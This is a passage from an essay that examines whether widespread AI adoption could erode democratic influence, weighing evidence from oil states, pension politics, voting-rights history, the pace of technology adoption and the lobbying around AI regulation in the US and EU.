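AI could weaken all three. Companies that use it would pay a larger share of taxes, software would do the work of clerks and some of the work of police, and better surveillance would let a government stop protests early. This could happen without anyone planning it, because states adopt AI to keep up with rivals, save money, and avoid factions and bribery among officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect that democratic processes "might persist formally but become less meaningful", which is very close to Crouch's thesis but with a different cause. In their most extreme scenario, the state comes to treat its population as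 a nuisance.

The claim about taxes has some arithmetic behind it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, quote a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise from taxes on work, as a share of national output:

R = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital owners' share of income, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, R is about 46 per cent of output when capital receives 40 per cent of income, but less than 10 per cent when capital receives 90 per cent. If AI made the economy five times larger, the government might still collect as much money as before, but most of the tax it could raise would come from other sources.

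Technology that reduces labour's share of income could still raise wages. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies this share is above the level that would maximise wages. The study warns that democracy might become less stable if workers own little of the capital. Its result shows that workers' pay could rise while their influence falls, for example if their strikes no longer cause much economic loss.

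Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax, a surcharge on AI use that governments would collect at the point of final sale. It would replace some of the lost revenue and reach companies that record their profits abroad. But Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistribution solves the political problem. If people live on payments from the state, it gains power over them at a time when they are losing influence over it.

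### What oil states show

Some governments, known as rentier states, already get most of their money without taxing their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as an example but don't test the claim on data. Michael Ross had tested it in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries relying more on oil exports were less democratic, after allowing for income and other differences. He also found signs that low taxes and generous spending reduced the pressure for democracy, and that oil paid for larger security forces.

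In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the view that reliance on oil makes countries less democratic. A country may depend on oil because a bad government has kept other industries from growing, in which case autocracy explains the dependence. They therefore tracked countries over time, using data going back to 1800, before most of them produced any oil. Growing reliance on oil or minerals did not make countries less democratic in the long run, and in some tests they became more democratic.

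Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a turning point. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oilfields. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil did hinder democracy after that change. Their explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing that the earlier result had failed, and the period since 1980 is short.

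If they are right, it matters who receives the money. Private companies, mostly American, now collect the revenue from AI. A country that buys their services and taxes them lightly resembles the state Crouch describes, which is weak against large firms. A country that taxed them heavily and relied on that revenue would move closer to a rentier state, so fixing one problem could worsen the other.

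Oil seems to have done more to keep autocrats in power than to destroy established democracies. Norway was democratic before it found oil, still taxes incomes heavily and saves most of its oil revenue in a fund. Alaska is a harder test because it abolished its income tax in 1980 and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. Its voters still cared what the state did. After Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend in 2016, Mike Dunleavy won the next election promising to pay it in full. The legislature refused to restore the full amount, so the voters' influence had limits. The federal constitution and courts also protect Alaskans, and a country that lived on AI revenue might not have similar protection.

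Irwin and colleagues exaggerate when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi citizens have free health care and pay no income tax, but they have very little say in how the country is governed. Saudi Arabia is therefore a better example of citizens living comfortably without political control than of citizens being neglected.

These studies test only the part of the argument about taxes. Oil states still need soldiers, clerks and a population that mostly obeys, whereas AI might reduce all three needs at once. The evidence from oil could therefore understate the danger, but it could also overstate it, because most of the countries behind Ross's result already had weak elections and courts.

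### Votes that do not depend on work

Retired people do little paid work and cannot strike, yet governments treat them well. Since 2011 the British state pension has normally risen each year by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. In Qatar, foreigners make up over 90 per cent of the workforce but have no vote and little influence over the government. In both countries the vote seems to matter more than economic usefulness. The comparison is imperfect because pensioners also own property, and working people expect to retire and have retired parents.

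The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites facing a revolt cannot just promise better treatment, because they could break their word once the danger passed. Extending the vote makes the promise harder to withdraw. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) uses this idea in a model of capitalism and cites a study by Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen, who found that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when revolution seemed more likely. On this view, elections are meant to keep working after the threat has gone, and they bind governments by law regardless of what citizens produce.

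*Crisis without Collapse* adds that such arrangements hold only through continued "political work". The American South shows what can happen without it. The US constitution had forbidden states to deny the vote on grounds of race since 1870, but Louisiana introduced literacy and property tests, and the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to under 1,500 in 1904. Louisiana's landowners depended heavily on Black labour throughout, so being needed did not protect these citizens either, which is a problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

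They would probably reply that enforcing election results has always meant persuading people who could refuse. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 forum post, suggests asking how many people must cooperate before a government can use force. That number hardly matters in the imagined ministry, because welfare offices don't use force, but it would matter a great deal if the police and armed forces went through the same ten-year change.

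### How fast decisions could pass to AI

Decisions may pass to automated systems more slowly than imagined. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did. Narayanan repeated the argument in a keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), published by AI as Normal Technology. In his account, new capabilities become products, some people adopt them early, and organisations then restructure around them, which takes longest. Factory owners who only replaced steam with electric power gained little. The larger gains depended on new layouts, training and labour laws, which took 40 years to develop.

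Narayanan's team also measured how reliably AI agents work. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, and so be useful for those, or it might fail unpredictably on any of them. Over about two years, accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only 5 or 10 percentage points. He concludes that an agent cannot yet be general-purpose, fully automated and used where the stakes are high all at once, though it can be any two of these. Benefit claims have high stakes, so by this reasoning the ministry should either keep people in charge or buy narrow software like the Dutch tax computer.

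However, governments do not always wait until a system is reliable before they use it, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. A welfare ministry that treats claimants badly does not lose them as a shop would lose customers, because they have no other ministry to go to. Narayanan also expects workers to stay in control of AI much as a crane operator controls a crane. But a minister who signs hundreds of AI-written drafts cannot check them as easily as the operator can see the load.

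Slow change can still be harmful, as the forum post *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out. A transformation can take decades and still differ in kind from earlier ones. Another post, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, notes that Narayanan himself expects AI to take over much of the decision-making of senior executives, and questions whether "normal" is the right word for that. Narayanan makes an exception for a future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even without one, the slower change his theory predicts would help citizens only if they used the extra time to respond.

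### Citizens who use AI and citizens who resist it

The same technology could make the ministry easier to monitor. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024) warn that AI may reduce human accountability, but they also expect it to tell people about their rights and give voters accurate information about policies. A claimant's AI assistant could check her decision letter against the law and draft an appeal in a minute. A charity could compare thousands of letters and find that the system rejects disabled applicants too often.

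Another possible benefit is more time for self-government. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) argues that self-government has always suffered because people have too little time for it, and that AI could free up time by taking over productive work. The paper does not present this as a prediction, because how people use freed time depends on institutions. Turnout did not rise as working hours fell over the twentieth century, which suggests that free time alone is not enough.

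Help from AI also carries risks. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that people who let a model form their opinions may become worse at forming their own, and that models can change how people vote. It recommends offering several options instead of one and making the help optional. In the imagined ministry, the larger risk may be the volume of appeals. If assistants produce ten times as many, the ministry will be tempted to automate its responses, and then nobody will read either the appeals or the replies.

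Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as passive. He argues that all their feedback loops make matters worse and that they leave out movements, strikes and conflict. They also expect a similar outcome everywhere, although the European Union, with stronger worker protection, may absorb the shock better than the United States. His examples of resistance range from the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI.

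These examples are a fair correction because they show that people resist, but they do not show that resistance works when workers are no longer needed. The British government put down the Luddites with troops, and the writers won because studios could not make films without them. Kulveit and colleagues could accept both cases and say that citizens must act while their labour still gives them leverage. The most useful evidence would come from people who forced a change in an automated system that could run without them, such as the groups that sued over SyRI.

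*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a different criticism, arguing that the whole framework depends on institutions being responsive enough today for citizens to notice and correct problems. If Gilens and Page were right about average Americans, AI would have little influence left to remove, and corrections that rely on that influence would fail. On the weaker reading of their data, ordinary citizens have some influence, though less than the affluent. They would then have more to lose, and the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise would apply more strongly.

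### Who sets the rules for AI companies

Crouch's theory predicts that the ministry's supplier will come to shape the rules. The regulation of AI companies allows an early test of this on a larger scale, because the firms that sell these systems have a strong interest in how governments control them.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on advanced AI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Companies can leave at any time, no court can enforce the accord, and Congress did not vote on it. This fits Crouch's theory well, although Congress might have passed nothing anyway because its members disagree.

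Laws such as Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act bind developers whether or not they consent, which counts against the idea that companies simply write their own rules. But companies can also shape binding laws. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, the governor negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies must still publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Comparing the drafts of SB 315 with what companies asked for would show whether the same thing happened in Illinois.

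Companies have also lost political fights in public. Several technology firms supported a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. Trump pursued a similar aim that December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The EU's AI Act bears on the imagined ministry because it classes software that decides who receives public benefits as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, were due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, the EU has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. Benefit systems fall under the earlier date, so ministries have 16 more months without these duties. Elected bodies approved the delay after industry lobbied hard for it.

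So far, legislatures decide whether there will be rules, and companies have a good deal of influence over how strict the rules are. Enforcement will be better evidence than further promises. Crouch's prediction will look weaker if a state fines a large developer and the developer pays and changes its conduct, and stronger if Congress replaces the state laws with something no tougher than the accord.
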